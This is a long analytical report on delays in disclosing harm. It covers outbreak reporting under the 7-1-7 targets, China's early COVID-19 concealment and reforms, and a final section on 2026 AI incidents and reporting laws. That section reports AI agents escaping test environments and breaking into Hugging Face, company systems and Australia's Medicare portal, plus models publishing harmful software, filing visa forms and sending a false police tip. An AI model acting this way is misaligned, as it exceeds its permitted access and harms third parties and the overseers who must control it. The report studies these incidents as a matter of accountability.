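Most of the detailed evidence on capacity comes from studies of the 7-1-7 target, which public health experts proposed in 2021. It gives a country 7 days to detect an outbreak after it emerges, 1 day to notify the responsible health authority, and 7 more days to complete a set of early response actions, such as sending investigators and confirming the cause in a laboratory.

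*Implementation of the 7-1-7 target for detection, notification, and response* (Bochner, Makumbi and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 41 events with officials in Brazil, Ethiopia, Liberia, Nigeria and Uganda. *Adoption and use of the 7-1-7 timeliness metrics* (Jetoh, Yeabah and colleagues, 2026) assessed almost every event that Liberia recorded over 18 months. *Adoption and use of the 7-1-7 metrics* (Mom, Seng and colleagues, 2026) made a similar assessment for Cambodia.

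| | Five countries, 2018 to 2022 | Liberia, January 2024 to June 2025 | Cambodia, January 2023 to July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Events assessed | 41 | 134 | 58 |
| Detected within 7 days | 22 (54%) | 97 (72%) | 36 (62%) |
| Authority notified within 1 day | 29 (71%) | 131 (98%) | 51 (88%) |
| Response complete within 7 days | 20 (49%) | 79 (59%) | 50 (86%) |
| Met all three targets | 11 (27%) | 58 (43%) | 28 (48%) |

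In all three studies, the median time was six days for detection and less than a day for notification. On these figures, health workers seldom kept an outbreak to themselves once they had found it, and finding it was the greater difficulty. In the five countries, the most common obstacle to detection was that health workers did not suspect the disease. In Cambodia, patients sought care late and private health workers often did not know what to look for. In Liberia, almost half of the 542 obstacles that officials recorded were shortages of money or problems with transport and supplies, including broken motorbikes and a lack of fuel.

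Money can shorten some of these delays. Bochner and colleagues cite a study from Nigeria in which a fund for early outbreak investigations cut the median response time from six days to two.

However, the studies were poorly suited to finding concealment. Under 7-1-7, an event counts as detected once someone has recorded it. If a doctor recognises an outbreak on day 3 but does not record it until day 20, the delay counts as slow detection, and notification can still appear prompt. Notification means telling a health authority inside the country. Experts were investigating the pneumonia in Heyuan on 2 January 2003, so Guangdong would have met the notification target at least 40 days before officials told the public about SARS.

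Officials in Liberia also had no obvious way to record fear, because none of the 36 standard categories they used for obstacles covered fear or pressure not to report. The closest category, a failure to follow notification procedures, appears once in their records. When Bochner and colleagues let officials describe obstacles in their own words, the most common obstacle to notification was "reporting failure", meaning that whoever detected the event did not tell the relevant authority. This accounted for 7 of 32 obstacles, but the label does not distinguish forgetting from deciding to keep quiet.

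Officials assessed their own work, and in the five-country study they also chose the events, so a ministry was unlikely to submit an outbreak it had covered up. About three in five of the obstacles in Liberia concerned targets that officials had met, so not every obstacle caused a late report. Liberia's results also look better than the earlier ones partly because 82 of its 134 events were mpox outbreaks, and a single suspected case of mpox triggers an alert.

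### What field epidemiologists see

The Asia-Pacific survey by Talwar and colleagues, published in January 2026, asked about fear and pressure as well as lack of staff. Lack of staff received the most "high impact" ratings. When "some impact" answers are included, 47 of the 56 respondents thought that fear of media exposure affected reporting, compared with 46 for lack of staff, 44 for economic fears and 39 for pressure not to report. Most respondents therefore thought that both lack of staff and fear affected reporting.

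One interviewee saw reporting improve during COVID-19, when the national government paid for surveillance officers in every municipality and city. When the money ended, most places went back to how they had been before.

Other accounts describe motives that extra staff would not change. One respondent wrote that disease control workers tend to conceal outbreaks because they see an outbreak as a sign of their own mistake. An interviewee tried to counter this fear by telling local staff that a preliminary report could be neither right nor wrong.

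For some barriers, it is hard to tell whether the cause is limited capacity or reluctance to report. Twenty respondents said that staff's lack of authority to report had a high impact. One explained that staff needed their superiors' permission to write up an outbreak, and had become uninterested and apprehensive. A superior who is slow to give permission may be overworked or may not want anyone to write the report.

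The survey collected opinions and did not measure delays in days. Only 14 of the 27 training programmes and networks that the researchers contacted passed on the invitation, and nobody knows how many people received it. Three quarters of the respondents worked in government health offices, and some of them may have been reluctant to criticise their employer, even anonymously. The respondents had also been trained to report outbreaks, so they are probably more willing to do so than ordinary clinic workers.

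Forty respondents rated training as highly helpful to reporting, and 40 said the same of sufficient surveillance resources, compared with 25 for rewarding people who report. Training and equipment would help a clinic that keeps missing outbreaks, but they would have made little difference in Beijing in March 2003, when the city government was hiding patients it already knew about.

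## Early COVID-19 information control and the reforms that followed

By the measures in those studies, China announced COVID-19 fairly quickly. Its authorities told WHO that the first known patient fell ill on 8 December 2019, and Wuhan issued its first public statement 23 days later, on 31 December. The median delay for outbreaks in WHO's bulletin was 32 days, and the delay for SARS was 87. Other accounts date the first COVID-19 illness to 1 December or 17 November, which would make the delay 30 or 44 days.

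The first statement did not warn that the disease could spread between people. The authorities did not confirm this until 20 January 2020, 24 days after a Wuhan doctor reported her suspicion. A study that uses the date of the first announcement would miss this second delay.

### The doctors' warnings

On 27 December, Zhang Jixian, the doctor who ran respiratory medicine at a Wuhan hospital, reported three members of one family with unexplained pneumonia. She thought they were unlikely to have fallen ill together unless the disease was infectious. The same day, a genomics company told Wuhan Central Hospital that fluid from a patient's lungs contained a new coronavirus, according to the chronology in the Congressional Research Service's *COVID-19 and China*.

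On 30 December Wuhan's health commission sent hospitals two urgent notices about the pneumonia, and someone leaked each of them online within 12 minutes. Ai Fen, head of the emergency department at Wuhan Central Hospital, received a laboratory report that wrongly identified the SARS virus, a close relative of the new one. She circled the word "SARS" in red and sent a picture of the report to colleagues. It reached Li Wenliang, an eye doctor at the same hospital, who told former classmates in a private chat group that there were seven confirmed cases of SARS.

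On 1 January the Wuhan police announced that they had dealt with eight people for spreading rumours, and national news outlets repeated the warning. The next day a senior hospital official rebuked Ai and told her not to discuss the pneumonia with anyone, even her husband. On 3 January the police made Li sign a letter that called his message a false statement. He caught the virus and died on 7 February, aged 33.

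Li misidentified the virus, but his classmates would have been right to take precautions. Early warnings often contain such mistakes because people send them before anyone has a reliable test, so a ban on false rumours also deters useful warnings.

### Samples and the genome

Hubei's health commission reportedly ordered genomics companies on 1 January to stop testing samples from Wuhan and destroy those they had. The National Health Commission, China's health ministry, then issued a confidential notice forbidding laboratories to publish anything about the virus without permission.

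The Wuhan Institute of Virology had the complete genome by 2 January and two other government laboratories had it by 5 January, but none of them published it. Zhang Yongzhen's team in Shanghai had also sequenced it by 5 January, and Zhang warned the commission that the virus was probably infectious. On 11 January his team posted the genome on a website for virologists, and the government laboratories released theirs within about a day.

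Laboratories need a viral genome to design a test and to check whether two patients have the same virus. *China delayed releasing coronavirus information for days at start of outbreak* (Los Angeles Times, 2020), an Associated Press investigation, reports that scientists in Thailand found a new coronavirus in a traveller from Wuhan but had no Chinese sequence to compare it with.

Commission officials later said that the notice was meant to prevent an accidental release of the virus, and to make results consistent by having four state laboratories identify it at the same time. The risk of a release justifies strict rules for live samples, but publishing a sequence cannot infect anyone. The need for consistent results might justify a few days' wait, but it does not explain why the laboratories still had not published almost a week after three of them had the genome. The investigation also attributes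 the delay to competition between Chinese health institutions.

Accounts disagree about when the authorities closed Zhang's laboratory. A Hong Kong newspaper dated the closure to 12 January, the day after he published, which made it look like a punishment for publishing. A later Associated Press investigation, carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer as *How the search for the origins of COVID-19 turned politically poisonous* (2024), dates it to 6 January, five days before he published and the day after he wrote a memo urging the authorities to act.

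### A case definition that hid the spread

From 3 January, Wuhan's health commission confirmed a case only if the patient had been to the Huanan seafood market, where many of the first patients worked, or had close contact with another patient who had. According to *Centralization vs Decentralization in Covid-19 Responses* (Lv, Luo and Duckett, 2022), the city added this condition to the national experts' rules.

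If 50 of 100 patients have a link to the market and 50 caught the virus elsewhere, the rule confirms only the first 50. Every confirmed case then has a link to the market, so closing it, as the authorities did on 1 January, seems to have dealt with the source.

Wuhan had announced 59 cases by 5 January, then gave no updates during its annual political meetings from 6 to 10 January. On 10 January, national experts met local officials and doctors in the city. A doctor who was there told Liu (*For Whom the Warning System Tolls*, 2021) that the city had 41 laboratory-confirmed cases and more than 100 suspected cases. The experts wanted both figures published. The next day the city announced only the 41, and it kept that figure until after 16 January, while the province held its own political meetings. That may have been an accurate count of positive tests, but to the public the outbreak appeared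 to have shrunk from 59 cases.

Officials were similarly cautious in describing contagion. In mid-January a National Health Commission official told visiting experts that "limited human-to-human transmission cannot be excluded". Medical staff in Wuhan had been falling ill with the same symptoms since December, but the authorities did not acknowledge this until 20 January.

On 14 January the health minister, Ma Xiaowei, gave provincial health officials a grim assessment in a confidential teleconference, according to the Associated Press' *China didn’t warn public of likely pandemic for 6 key days*. The national authorities told Hubei to begin temperature checks at transport hubs and cut down on large gatherings, but did not tell the public. Four days later, unaware of the minister's assessment, a Wuhan community of 40,000 households held its annual New Year banquet.

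### Why the direct reporting system failed

The reporting system that China built after SARS should have alerted Beijing before the end of December. More than five cases of unexplained pneumonia in one area were supposed to trigger an investigation by the national disease control centre, the China CDC. By 30 December, local disease control offices in Wuhan had counted 25 such cases.

Doctors could not enter cases in the system themselves, so they reported them to their hospital's public health department, which had access. In Wuhan, these departments telephoned the local disease control office instead of entering the cases. On 3 January, an official there told one hospital to report the disease only when superiors gave notice, according to a leaked hospital document described in a New York Times report that the NZ Herald republished. In early January, the city and then the province had to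 approve each confirmed case before a hospital could enter it.

Gao Fu, the head of the China CDC, learned of the outbreak on the evening of 30 December from group chats where people were sharing the leaked notices. Nine months earlier, he had said he was very confident that nothing like SARS would happen again. He called his counterpart in Wuhan and learned that the number of cases was well above the reporting threshold. The political scientist Dali Yang describes the call in Good Authority's *China’s early warning system didn’t work on covid-19. Here’s the story* (2020).

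China Daily (2020) quotes an official who said that hospitals could report cases directly and independently. That was true on paper, but Lv and colleagues point out several weaknesses in the rules:

- **The China CDC could not give orders.** It ran the system and offered technical advice, but had no authority over hospitals or even over its own local branches.
- **Nobody had to use the system.** The law punished concealing an epidemic, but did not punish a hospital that reported by telephone instead. The two-hour deadline for unknown diseases was only an administrative standard.
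- **Local governments ran most emergencies.** Under a 2007 law, they decided how serious an outbreak was and when to warn the public, unless it reached the highest of four levels.

Health officials in Wuhan depended on the city's leaders for promotion, so they followed those leaders' orders over advice from Beijing. The leaders' careers still depended mainly on stability and growth, as they had during SARS. Bad news in January would have threatened both by disrupting the political meetings and the holiday tourist season. Officials also remembered the dismissals that followed SARS.

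Some officials probably believed the danger was small. Shao Yiming, a virologist at the China CDC, thought Wuhan's leaders expected the outbreak to die out as bird flu outbreaks had. Yang (2026), in *Will China Respond to the Next Novel Infectious Disease Better?*, agrees that officials and experts gave too much weight to the market and too little to human-to-human transmission. But their own case definition excluded much of the evidence that could have corrected them.

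The system had worked in other cases. In November 2019 the China CDC warned the public about pneumonic plague in Inner Mongolia after only two cases. But plague, like dengue, is a familiar disease, and those cases appeared in a sparsely populated area. Wuhan, by contrast, had an unexplained pneumonia just before the city's most important meetings of the year.

### Local and central responsibility

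| When | What the authorities held back | Who was mainly responsible |
|---|---|---|
| Late December | Cases missing from the national system | Wuhan's health authorities and hospitals |
| 1 January | Samples at private companies | Hubei's health commission, reportedly |
| 1 to 3 January | Doctors' warnings | Wuhan's police and hospital managers |
| Early January to 11 January | The genome | The National Health Commission |
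| 6 to 17 January | New and suspected cases | Wuhan's and Hubei's health commissions |
| 14 to 20 January | The minister's assessment | The National Health Commission |

Local officials concealed the outbreak in December. Their deception explains less of the concealment from 31 December, when the National Health Commission sent its first experts to Wuhan. One of the experts anonymously told the Chinese magazine Caijing that local officials had not fully cooperated, so the commission may not have known how many people were ill. But the commission itself had imposed the ban on publishing, and by 14 January its minister knew enough to prepare the provinces.

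Lv and colleagues blame local leaders more. They note that on 15 January Ma reportedly suggested restricting mass gatherings and travel out of the city, but Wuhan held its holiday events anyway. Because the advice was private, local leaders could ignore it without having to explain themselves to residents.

It is harder to establish what the top leaders knew. Xi Jinping, China's leader, said in February that he had called for measures against the virus at a meeting on 7 January. Reports published at the time did not mention this, and the party's main newspaper first mentioned the outbreak on 21 January. If Xi's account is right, the leadership had discussed the virus almost two weeks before the public learned that it was contagious.

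The Chinese government denies suppressing information and says it reported the outbreak to WHO immediately. It did inform WHO far sooner than during SARS. But WHO's headquarters first learned of the outbreak from a ProMED post translating a Chinese news article, and WHO's Beijing office formally asked the government for verification on 1 January. The treaty allows 24 hours for a reply, but regular reports to WHO began on 3 January by China's own timeline. The New York Times report says the government informed WHO's Beijing office on 31 December. WHO's first formal statement gave the same date but did not say who had informed the office.

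WHO publicly praised China's openness while its officials complained in private. Its representative in Beijing, Gauden Galea, told colleagues that China was giving them information "15 minutes before it appears on CCTV", the state broadcaster. WHO officials feared they would lose what access they had if they criticized China publicly.

Wuhan's mayor, Zhou Xianwang, said on national television that the law prevented him from releasing information without permission from higher authorities. His explanation is partly convincing, because formal announcements about infectious diseases were the national commission's responsibility. But the law did not require the city to narrow its case definition, and its leaders could have cancelled the banquet without announcing anything. In February the party dismissed the party secretaries of Hubei and Wuhan, who ranked above the governor and the mayor, but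 Zhou was still in office in May.

### What an earlier response could have changed

The New York Times report cites an estimate that aggressive action a week earlier, in mid-January, could have cut infections by two thirds. If so, infections must have tripled in a week, doubling about every four and a half days.

The two-thirds figure assumes that officials could have imposed equally strict controls a week sooner and that people would have complied as well as they later did, so it estimates the effect of earlier action. Openness alone would probably have achieved less, because announcing the outbreak would not have closed railway stations or added hospital beds. It would still have helped people avoid crowds and doctors protect themselves, and the government could hardly have locked down a city of 11 million without disclosing the reason.

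Events abroad also show the limits of disclosure. After 20 January every government knew the virus was contagious, yet many, including the United States, took weeks or months to respond.

### China's reforms

The government set up a stronger national disease control administration in 2021, but the main legal changes took until 2025. Yang thinks this was partly because the leadership was presenting its strict control of the virus as a success, which made it hard to examine the early mistakes.

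A revised infectious disease law, in effect since 1 September 2025, allows officials to apply the strictest category of controls to an outbreak before anyone knows the cause. A separate law on public health emergencies followed in November. Together the laws forbid concealment, delay and interference with reports, and lawmakers planned immunity for people who report. New rules require hospitals to watch for unusual signals, such as a rise in visits to fever clinics, and the authorities monitor online drug sales. The public can report by hotline or phone app. In February 2026 the government announced rewards for the first people and institutions to report a major outbreak.

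These changes mostly help doctors who report. It is less clear that they would protect someone in Li's position, who warned his classmates rather than reporting through an official channel. Beijing's city government had already passed a rule in 2020 that people would not be held responsible for false reports made without malice.

The reforms do less to change what a city's party secretary stands to lose. The new administration must uphold the party's leadership, and local governments keep much of their authority. Yang expects China to handle the next outbreak better than it handled the one in Wuhan, particularly once the central leadership decides the threat is serious. He is less confident about the first uncertain days, when reporting can still damage an official's career. Lv and colleagues suggest connecting the reporting system directly to hospitals' diagnostic records, so it could detect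 an outbreak without anyone's permission.

### Travel bans after prompt reports

Governments that report quickly may be punished for it. South Africa promptly reported the Omicron variant of COVID-19 in November 2021, and other countries responded with travel bans on several countries in southern Africa. Because a report can hurt the whole region, neighbouring governments may also press a country to keep quiet.

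Similarly, after Mexico promptly reported swine flu in 2009, 20 countries banned its pork (Bates, Moon and colleagues, 2026, *Policy challenges in the provision of COVID-19 border screening*). Mexico's exports of fresh and chilled pork to Japan fell by more than 60 percent, according to *Trust, risk, and the challenge of information sharing during a health emergency*.

China, which was slow to share information, also faced restrictions. By 3 April 2020, 96 countries had introduced a border measure against COVID-19. COVID-19 was much more dangerous than swine flu, so the cases are too different to show whether countries that report promptly are treated more mildly. But a health minister looking at them would see little sign that prompt reporting is rewarded.

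Countries that impose travel bans benefit from them, though perhaps not much. A review cited by Bates and colleagues found that travel bans and border screening delay the start of an epidemic by one to three weeks, but the quality of the evidence varied widely.

### Denials in Tanzania

In 2019 critics accused Tanzania of withholding information about suspected Ebola, which the government denied. The government later issued denials about COVID-19 and, in January 2025, about Marburg virus, a relative of Ebola. *Trust, risk, and the challenge of information sharing during a health emergency* argues that silence can be a rational response to the losses a government expects from disclosure. Even Kenya, across the continent from the West African Ebola epidemic, lost visitors who said they were afraid of catching the disease.

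This makes a denial understandable, but it can still cause harm because doctors who believe it may not test for the disease. That happened to the Thai boy with bird flu, whose mother had suggested the right diagnosis.

### The amended regulations and the pandemic agreement

WHO's member states amended the 2005 health regulations in 2024, and the changes took effect in September 2025. Under a new paragraph, WHO should consider the need to keep health workers, medical supplies and food moving when it makes recommendations during an emergency. This could make reporting slightly more attractive, because a country that reports an outbreak needs outside help to reach it.

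The paragraph does little about the larger losses. It guides WHO's advice, which governments have often ignored, and does not compensate a country for lost tourism or exports. A ban on Mexican pork would cost Mexico as much as before.

Negotiators finalised the text of a separate pandemic agreement on 16 April 2025 and sent it to the World Health Assembly, WHO's governing body, for approval. An early draft committed governments not to interfere unduly with trade in ingredients for medicines. That would help a country obtain treatments but would not protect its own exports.

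*Trust, risk, and the challenge of information sharing during a health emergency* proposes a fund for countries that report as required and suffer most from restrictions. The fund would have to pay quickly. The World Bank already had an emergency fund for poor countries when COVID-19 began, but it released money late and, according to critics, set overly strict conditions. A finance minister who expects help on those terms is in much the same position as the Vietnamese farmers who had to pay for feed months before compensation arrived.

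## AI developers' incident disclosures and reporting rules, 2025 to 2026

When an AI system causes harm, its developer often holds the only detailed record of what happened, much as a health ministry may hold the only positive test. In 2026 four American developers (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta) acknowledged that their AI agents had entered other organisations' computer systems without permission. An AI agent is a program that uses an AI model to carry out a task over many steps, such as searching websites and running code.

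Most of these incidents happened during evaluations, which test what a model can do. To measure hacking ability, developers often switch off some of the public version's safeguards, so these tests are safe only if the model cannot reach real systems.

### The incidents

The best-known case involved Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. According to Business Today's *Now, Google Gemini becomes latest AI model to break out*, more than 1,000 OpenAI agents got out of a test environment in July, coordinated on a message board and broke into Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI's technical report of August 2026 and Fortune's coverage of it date the attack to 11–13 July. Hugging Face disclosed the breach on 16 July, four days before OpenAI found that its agents were probably responsible.

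Several other breaches occurred during exercises run by a single supplier, Irregular, which tests models for developers. The exercises required a model to find hidden information on a fictional company's computers. The models were told they had no internet access, but a configuration mistake gave them access, and they entered real companies' systems. Constantin (2026) reports in *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* that Irregular later confirmed that the breaches at all four developers were part of the same issue.

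Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) says one of its models obtained login details and several hundred rows of a company's live data. Another model published harmful software that ran on 15 real systems. Google said its Gemini model entered three companies' systems but stopped each time it recognised that the company was real.

In June an OpenAI agent researching medical spending got into the statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The agent reached non-public files, but OpenAI found no evidence that it had seen patient records. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) describes this as possibly the first known case of an AI agent hacking a government website.

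Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, recounts two other cases, which Anthropic disclosed in October. One model had to fill in a practice copy of a US government form. When the copy failed to load, the model used the real State Department website and submitted 20 incomplete visa applications, none of which the department processed. Another model sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police.

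| Case | Event | Developer knew | Affected party told | Public told | Who revealed it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Hugging Face | 11 to 13 July | 20 July | Found the breach itself | 16 July (OpenAI's role: 21 July) | Hugging Face, then OpenAI |
| Anthropic, three organisations | From April | 24 July | 27 July, but one could not be reached | 30 July | Anthropic |
| OpenAI, Irregular's tests | May | 29 July | By 4 August | 4 August | OpenAI |
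| Google, three companies | May | End of July | By 18 September | 18 September | Google, after a newspaper asked |
| OpenAI, Medicare portal | 19 June | By 12 August | 10 September | 24 September | Australia's prime minister |
| Anthropic, visa forms | May and August | By October | By October | October | Anthropic |
| Anthropic, false police tip | July | Late September | Early October | October | Anthropic |

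### Records that nobody had read

In most of these cases, the longest delay came before the developer discovered the incident. Anthropic took at least 12 weeks to discover its earliest breach, then three days to contact the organisations and another three to publish.

The delay was in detection, and Anthropic could have avoided much of it. It already had the records but began searching them only on 23 July, two days after OpenAI's disclosure about Hugging Face. The search covered 141,006 test runs, and Anthropic had identified all three incidents by the next day. Anthropic acknowledges that it and Irregular could have reviewed the records more thoroughly, and that monitoring the tests as they ran would have helped. Nothing suggests that either company deliberately avoided looking.

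The UK government's AI Security Institute began a test on 25 July in which models from OpenAI and another developer went beyond the permitted scope. The institute's security monitoring detected unusual data transfers three days later, and staff contained the activity within about an hour. According to OpenAI (2026), the institute informed the company on 3 August, and the company published an account the next day, ten days after the test began.

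The victims often noticed nothing, although Hugging Face was an exception. The two organisations that Anthropic managed to reach had not detected its models, and the Australian government had not detected OpenAI's agent.

IT Brew's *What does good rogue agent disclosure etiquette look like?* reports that Manifold Security, an AI security company, counted 59 public incidents between July 2025 and September 2026 in which agents took harmful actions that their operators had not intended. The median time from the first action to disclosure was 70 days, more than twice the 32 days that Kluberg and colleagues found for disease outbreaks. The comparison is rough, because Manifold's list covers a new kind of event and, like the outbreak data, leaves out anything that stayed hidden. Only 24 percent of the disclosures fully explained the root cause, and only 12 percent gave the exact model and version.

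### When Google's delay began

Accounts of Google's delay differ because they count from different dates. The first news reports came about four months after the breaches in May. Fischer and Presta (2026) write in *AI Goes Off Script* that Google waited nearly two months to tell the public.

The second figure is the better measure of how long Google stayed silent, because Google apparently did not know about the breaches until late July. Anthropic informed Irregular on 27 July and says that neither company knew of the configuration mistake before the July review. Irregular says it told the developers concerned in late July, and OpenAI heard from it on 29 July. Google therefore probably learned of its incidents between 27 and 31 July, 49 to 53 days before the news came out on 18 September. The two to three months before Google learned of them were a detection delay.

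Seven weeks is still long compared with OpenAI's response: it learned of its own breach from Irregular at about the same time and published six days later. Google said nothing publicly until The Wall Street Journal contacted it that week, according to Asianet Newsable's *GOOGL's Gemini Breached Three Real Companies During Cybersecurity Test, Says Report*.

Google said public disclosure was unnecessary because the model had caused no harm and had stopped by itself. It compared the incidents to a "bug bounty", in which security researchers look for weaknesses and report them to the organisation affected. The comparison has some merit, since Google informed federal authorities and the three companies that could fix the weaknesses. But companies that offer bug bounties invite people to test their systems, and these three had not invited Google. While the incidents were secret, outsiders also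 could not question Google's judgement that they were harmless.

The Record reports that Irregular, a testing company, declined to say whether developers other than OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta were affected. Irregular's statement, *Addressing Recent Incidents*, mentioned "a few interactions" in which models had acted against real systems, but did not give the number of incidents. Irregular depends on developers for its business, so it has a reason to let them make their own announcements.

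The silence may even have made the events look worse than they were. Constantin points out that separate announcements made it seem that several developers had independently lost control of their models, when much of the problem was one badly configured test environment.

### The month before OpenAI told Australia

The Australian government released almost 100 pages of emails and text messages about the Medicare breach on 23 November. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* uses them to reconstruct the delay:

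| Interval (Australian dates) | Length |
|---|---|
| Breach on 19 June to OpenAI's internal record of it | At most 54 days |
| Internal record, by 12 August, to OpenAI's email on 10 September | At least 29 days |
| Email to the prime minister's office hearing of the breach | 9 days |
| Prime minister's office hearing of it to public announcement | 5 days |

Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency* counts one more day between the breach and the email because it uses the American date for the breach and the Australian date for the email.

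OpenAI sent its email to a mailbox that Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal, keeps for security tips from the public. Staff checked it once a day and did not see the message for almost 36 hours. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese criticised both the delay and the way OpenAI gave notice. OpenAI had known of the incident for at least 29 days before it sent the email, so its own wait accounted for much more of the delay than the mailbox did.

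Services Australia confirmed the weakness on 15 September and took the portal offline that evening. Three days later an aide to the responsible minister asked whether OpenAI would make the incident public. The agency's head of information security replied that he would contact OpenAI, and later wrote that he would ask the company to agree to publish nothing "without mutual agreement". The portal was already offline, so publication could hardly have helped another attacker. But the agency was still checking its logs, and officials may have wanted to know the extent of the breach before answering questions about it.

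OpenAI attributed the delay mainly to the size of its search. After the Hugging Face attack, it began reviewing its agents' past activity, a search covering 50 petabytes of data. AI systems flagged suspicious material for people to examine, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI backs Singapore’s call for AI incident transparency*. The size of the search is a good reason for not finding the June breach until August, but it does not explain the month of delay that followed.

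Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, said the company contacts an affected organisation once it is confident it has identified an incident. He added that some governments want a deep analysis first, while others want to know immediately. A false alarm does waste the recipient's time and damage the sender's credibility. But in this case Services Australia needed only four days, including a weekend, to confirm the weakness after seeing a short email, so a preliminary warning in August would probably have been enough.

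Fischer and Presta report that OpenAI apologised to Australia and admitted that it should have shared preliminary findings sooner instead of waiting to finish its investigation. Lehane said OpenAI "should have been a lot faster".

On 16 September, before Australia announced the breach, OpenAI published a framework for reporting cases in which its models misbehave, together with six reports. According to an email in the Australian documents, which cites news coverage, OpenAI would publish incidents that were ready for disclosure within six business days and those needing a minor investigation within 12. Tom's Hardware reports that cases affecting a third party go on a "Slow Track", on which OpenAI intends to publish an initial notice "as soon as possible". Publishing a weakness before the victim has fixed it can invite further attacks, but this approach leaves the cases that matter most to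 outsiders without a fixed deadline for publication.

### Share listings and other stakes

OpenAI and Anthropic both had commercial reasons to worry about bad news. The Miami Herald reported that Anthropic had filed confidentially for a US share listing by June 2026, and the company filed publicly by late October. Infosecurity Magazine's *Confronting What Lurks in the Shadows* mentions a rumour that OpenAI was also planning a listing.

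A company about to sell shares does not want to alarm investors, but it also has a reason to disclose incidents, because investors who discover a hidden one after buying shares may sue. Incidents can also create political pressure. After the Hugging Face attack, critics demanded slower model releases and tougher regulation, either of which could cost a developer far more than repairing a test environment.

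Hoefer notes that a detailed account of what failed and when engineers found out could also help a plaintiff, regulator or prosecutor. So far the legal risk from the breaches themselves seems modest. The main US computer crime law requires proof that someone intentionally gained unauthorised access, which is hard to show when an AI agent acted without instructions.

There is little evidence that these stakes caused the delays. Anthropic disclosed its three breaches within six days of finding them, while it was preparing its listing. Google, whose parent company Alphabet has been listed for years, waited seven weeks. Alphabet's shares were up 0.25 percent in after-hours trading when the news broke. That is only one evening's trading, but it gives no sign that investors punished the disclosure.

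### What companies tell investors

If OpenAI and Anthropic became listed companies, they would have a new duty to disclose cybersecurity incidents. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) requires listed companies to report such an incident within four business days of deciding that it is material, meaning important to investors (Merken and Scarcella, 2026, *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?*).

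Companies rarely mention AI incidents in their filings. Chincholikar and Chawla (2026), in *The AI incident disclosure shadow*, started with the AI Incident Database, a public collection based on media reports. Of its 1,389 incidents dated 2019 to 2026, they matched 307 to 21 companies listed in the United States. Alphabet and Meta accounted for more than half. The researchers then searched each company's annual, quarterly and current reports for the 12 months after the incident and recorded the most specific mention:

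| Most specific mention in the filings | Incidents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The incident itself | 4 | 1.3% |
| Only a related lawsuit, investigation or other legal consequence | 3 | 1.0% |
| General language about the same technology or type of harm | 278 | 90.6% |
| Nothing related | 22 | 7.2% |

The general language was often only loosely relevant, matching both the technology and the harm in just 84 of the 278 cases. The incidents that companies disclosed mostly had large financial or legal consequences, such as effects of about $304 million at the property company Zillow and $478 million at Cruise, General Motors' self-driving car business. Companies disclosed 2 of 42 severe incidents and 4 of 215 limited ones, too few to tell whether severity made a difference.

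The count seems reliable. The researchers read the full filings for 40 incidents with no specific mention and found no disclosure that their search had missed. They moved one of the three cases in the second row to the first after rechecking it, but the total is still seven.

The low rate does not show that companies broke the law or hid anything, because every incident was already public and most were probably too small to matter to an investor in Alphabet. The study also did not count press releases or company blogs, where developers announced most of the 2026 breaches. It excluded private companies, and many of its incidents involved products such as self-driving cars, so it is only indirect evidence about AI agents. Still, it suggests that a share listing would give the public little information about incidents that cost the developer little money.

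Chincholikar and Chawla did not check whether companies added their general warnings after an incident. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026) sets out a way to check this for 1,901 incidents by comparing what a company's filings said about the type of risk before and after each one.

### The reporting rules

No US federal law clearly requires developers to report that an AI agent has broken into another organisation's systems. Merken and Scarcella write that developers who find alarming behaviour in a test may have no clear duty to publish it unless the incident exposes personal data, harms consumers, matters to investors or falls under industry-specific rules. Three states have passed laws specifically for developers of the most powerful models.

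| Rule or request | What triggers a report | Deadline | Penalty or enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | A critical safety incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Up to $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Essentially the same definition | 72 hours, plus a 24-hour warning if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million for later violations |
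| Illinois' SB 315, from January 2027 | Essentially the same definition | 72 hours | Independent audits of compliance |
| EU AI Act | A serious incident | Without undue delay | Up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| White House demand, October 2026 | Incidents involving a developer's models | Immediately | No federal law clearly requires it |
| Singapore's request, October 2026 | AI incidents | Immediately | None |

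Infobae (2026) reports that New York's 72-hour deadline runs from when a company determines that an incident has occurred, or learns facts that make it reasonable to believe one has. A developer therefore could not wait until it was confident, as OpenAI did with Australia. On 10 November the state opened a portal where large developers must register before 1 January 2027, and the public will be able to report suspected incidents to the same office.

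If the Medicare breach had met the definitions and OpenAI had discovered it on 12 August, OpenAI would have had to report it by 15 August in New York and by 27 August in California. It told Services Australia on 10 September. But neither deadline would have shortened the 54 days before OpenAI knew of the breach, and the laws would have required it to notify a US state office, not Services Australia.

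### Why Hugging Face fell below California's threshold

GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* reports that California officials said the attack on Hugging Face did not meet the state's threshold for mandatory reporting. The law defines a critical safety incident as one of four kinds of event:

- Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights (the files that contain what it has learned), alters them or steals them, and this results in death or injury.
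- A catastrophic risk becomes reality and causes harm.
- A developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. This does not count if it happens in a test designed to provoke such behaviour.

A catastrophic risk is one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage in a single incident.

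OpenAI lost control of its agents, but nobody was hurt, and there were no reports of damage anywhere near $1 billion. The provision on deception comes closest to applying, since the agents bypassed OpenAI's internal controls. But it would require showing that the agents deceived OpenAI to do so, and that this revealed a materially greater risk of catastrophe. People could reasonably disagree about both points, and OpenAI, which has most of the evidence, would be the first to decide.

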